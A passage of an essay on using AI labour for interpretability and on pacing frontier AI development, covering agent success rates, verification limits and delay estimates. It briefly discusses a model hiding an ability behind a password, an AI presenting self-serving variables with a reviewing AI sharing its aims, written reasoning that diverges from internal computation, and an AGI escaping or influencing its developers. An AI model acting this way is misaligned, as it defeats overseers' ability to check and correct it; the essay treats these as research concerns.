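The vault's designers could use a similar process to correct a variable that classified a fake as a diamond. Barez would judge the agent's explanations by whether they help experts catch mistakes, which is a better test than whether experts find them convincing. But the full system is still a proposal, and the doctor has to know enough to notice the error.

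AI's performance on some parts of the process has been measured. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Only about 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8 for predicting when the neuron was active, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4 was much weaker than the models of 2026, but even a better labeller can't find a clear meaning in a neuron that doesn't have one. This fits Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's finding that a language model's descriptions held up far more often in OpenAI's sparse network than in an ordinary one.

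Barez also cites evidence that models trained to explain their own calculations do so better than outside models. This supports tailcalled's expectation, because a stronger AI might be better at explaining its own concepts. But people would then be relying on the AI they are trying to check, and Barez warns that the reasoning a model writes out often does not match its internal calculations.

Interpretability researchers usually have no program that can check their answers the way Lean checks a mathematician's proofs. The research group PIRAMID is trying to supply one by making artificial data with known hidden variables. The group trained a small network on such data and found that simple probes could read the hidden variables more easily from the network's activations than from the raw input. It plans to produce a benchmark for interpretability tools within the next year. An AI could then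 try thousands of methods and get a score for each without waiting for a person.

Researchers can also hide something in a real language model and see whether a tool finds it. In one of PIRAMID's tests, a 70-billion-parameter model showed an ability only when the user gave a password. An automated search recovered 85% of the hidden performance from fewer than 64 prompts. Tests like these could make AI labour much more useful for interpretability. But a method that finds planted variables may not find a diamond in a world-model, and PIRAMID is still studying which artificial data resemble natural data closely enough.

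### What can agents do without help?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), based on measurements of its own staff's work, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

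Agents needed more supervision on longer tasks. More than half of their successful tasks of four to eight hours required at least one human intervention, and they rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

How useful a 46% success rate is depends on whether anyone can recognise success. Suppose each attempt has an independent 46% chance of working, and a program can mark the result reliably. After four attempts, the chance of at least one success is

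$$1 - 0.54^4 \approx 0.91$$

Extra attempts don't help much if nobody can tell which ones worked. A project that needs five steps in a row, each with a 46% chance of success and no chance to catch a mistake, succeeds about 2% of the time ($0.46^5 \approx 0.02$). Real attempts are not independent, because an agent often repeats its mistakes, but being able to check the work would still make a large difference. This helps explain why AI has made more progress on proofs than on interpreting the concepts in a network.

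### Who checks the work?

Wentworth and Lorell expect to hand some work to AI if AGI is coming soon. But they write in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that progress would probably still depend mostly on how much people understand, since people have to distinguish real progress from "slop". They therefore plan to keep working on the foundations until very late. A simple formula shows how much this could matter. If people must do a fraction $h$ of the work themselves and AI does the rest $s$ times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

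$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

If a quarter of the work is human judgement and AI does the rest 100 times faster, the work as a whole goes about 3.9 times faster. That is roughly the productivity increase Wentworth and Lorell had said they needed. Making the AI infinitely fast would raise the overall speedup only to 4.

Better tests would reduce the share of the work that people must do, as Lean has done for proofs. But even a good test can let through mostly bad answers when good ones are rare. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 variables for "diamond", and ten are reliable enough to use. A test that passes 95% of the reliable ones and 5% of the others would pass about ten reliable variables and 50 unreliable ones. People would then have to tell them apart, probably by looking for unusual fakes that the test had missed.

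The AI's errors might also be systematic. An AI with aims of its own might present a variable that serves those aims, and a second AI reviewing the work might share them. This is much less worrying for proofs, because Lean can check them and people don't have to trust whoever wrote them. No such checker exists for the claim that a variable will track diamonds in every situation.

### Would the help come too late?

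Ruthenis expected general-purpose methods to produce his readable world-model, so people would only have to make sense of it. He thought this would take very little labour compared with building the next generation of language models. If language models kept improving, they could also help people understand the world-model.

A commenter answered that automating that much of the work would require fully automated AI research. By then, people would more or less have AGI, so human researchers would gain little by working on the plan now. The commenter also thought that making AIs readable took expensive human labour, and that developers would get more from making unreadable AIs stronger. The objection has some force, because Ruthenis had not yet found the methods he was counting on.

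In 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis while still failing at most of OpenAI's tasks on code for running models, so AI can be superhuman at part of the research well before AGI. This helps researchers who have already reduced their part of the problem to mathematics. Those still looking for the right definitions may have to wait for an AI with better judgement, which could arrive only shortly before AGI.

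The same labour also speeds up the development of AGI. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents already produce more than three days of research output for every human day. Developers can score much of their capabilities research automatically, for example by measuring how well a model predicts text. Researchers looking for the concept of "human flourishing" in a network have no comparable score. Unless developers decide otherwise, AI labour will therefore probably help capabilities research more than interpretability research.

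Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. Two days at that rate would more than cover the $40,000 Ruthenis said he needed for a year. More computing power could allow many more experiments and proofs, but it would not settle what counts as a good definition.

### What could a delay add?

Some of the people building these systems want more time. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories said the world lacks the tools to pace automated AI research deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Kahn reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. In *We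 Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also argued for slower progress in capabilities, so that work on preventing the risks could keep up.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. He said Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

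*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these measures would achieve. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that developers apply them the whole time that AI is automating more and more of AI research.

| Measure | Superhuman AI researcher | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
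| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later |

In the model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the company can use what it learns when training starts.

Waiting periods have more effect because they apply again to every new model, but they don't stop research either, because researchers continue with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model of AI progress and estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he had hoped for.

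Suppose the research the utility-maximiser needs has a median of eight years and AGI a median of two, which gave the research a 20% chance of finishing first. If a pause postpones AGI by $D$ years while the research continues at full speed, the chance becomes

$$P(\text{research first}) = 1 - 0.8 \times 2^{-D/8}$$

| Delay to AGI | Chance that the research finishes first |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.20 |
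| 126 days | 0.22 |
| 1 year | 0.27 |
| 2 years | 0.33 |
| 5 years | 0.48 |
| 10 years | 0.66 |

A pause would have to last about five and a half years to give an even chance of closing the gap. It could be shorter if AI made the research much faster, but no length would be enough if the problem had no workable solution.

A year's pause could be more useful after developers have trained an AGI, but before they let it act freely, than it would be now, because they can't test the target concept in the AGI's own world-model until that model exists. They would need to be confident that the AGI could not escape or influence them while they studied it.

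A waiting period could also give interpretability researchers a head start, which the estimated delays leave out. Amodei's proposal restricts the use of a new model to improve the capabilities of future models but would leave researchers free to use it for interpretability, so they would have the strongest AI for 60 to 90 days before capabilities researchers did. The advantage would be modest if the older model was nearly as good. Somebody would also have to decide which research counts as interpretability, since a better understanding of a model can help developers make it more capable.

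Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help. America's lead over China is much shorter than the many years needed, so such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the offer of an agreement was serious, and then try to negotiate one. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

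Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and believes companies can build it safely. The prospects for the utility-maximiser design depend heavily on whether he is right about how much time safety work needs. A few extra months would help researchers who had already found the right variable and needed to test it, but would do little if they still lacked a theory of how to find it.
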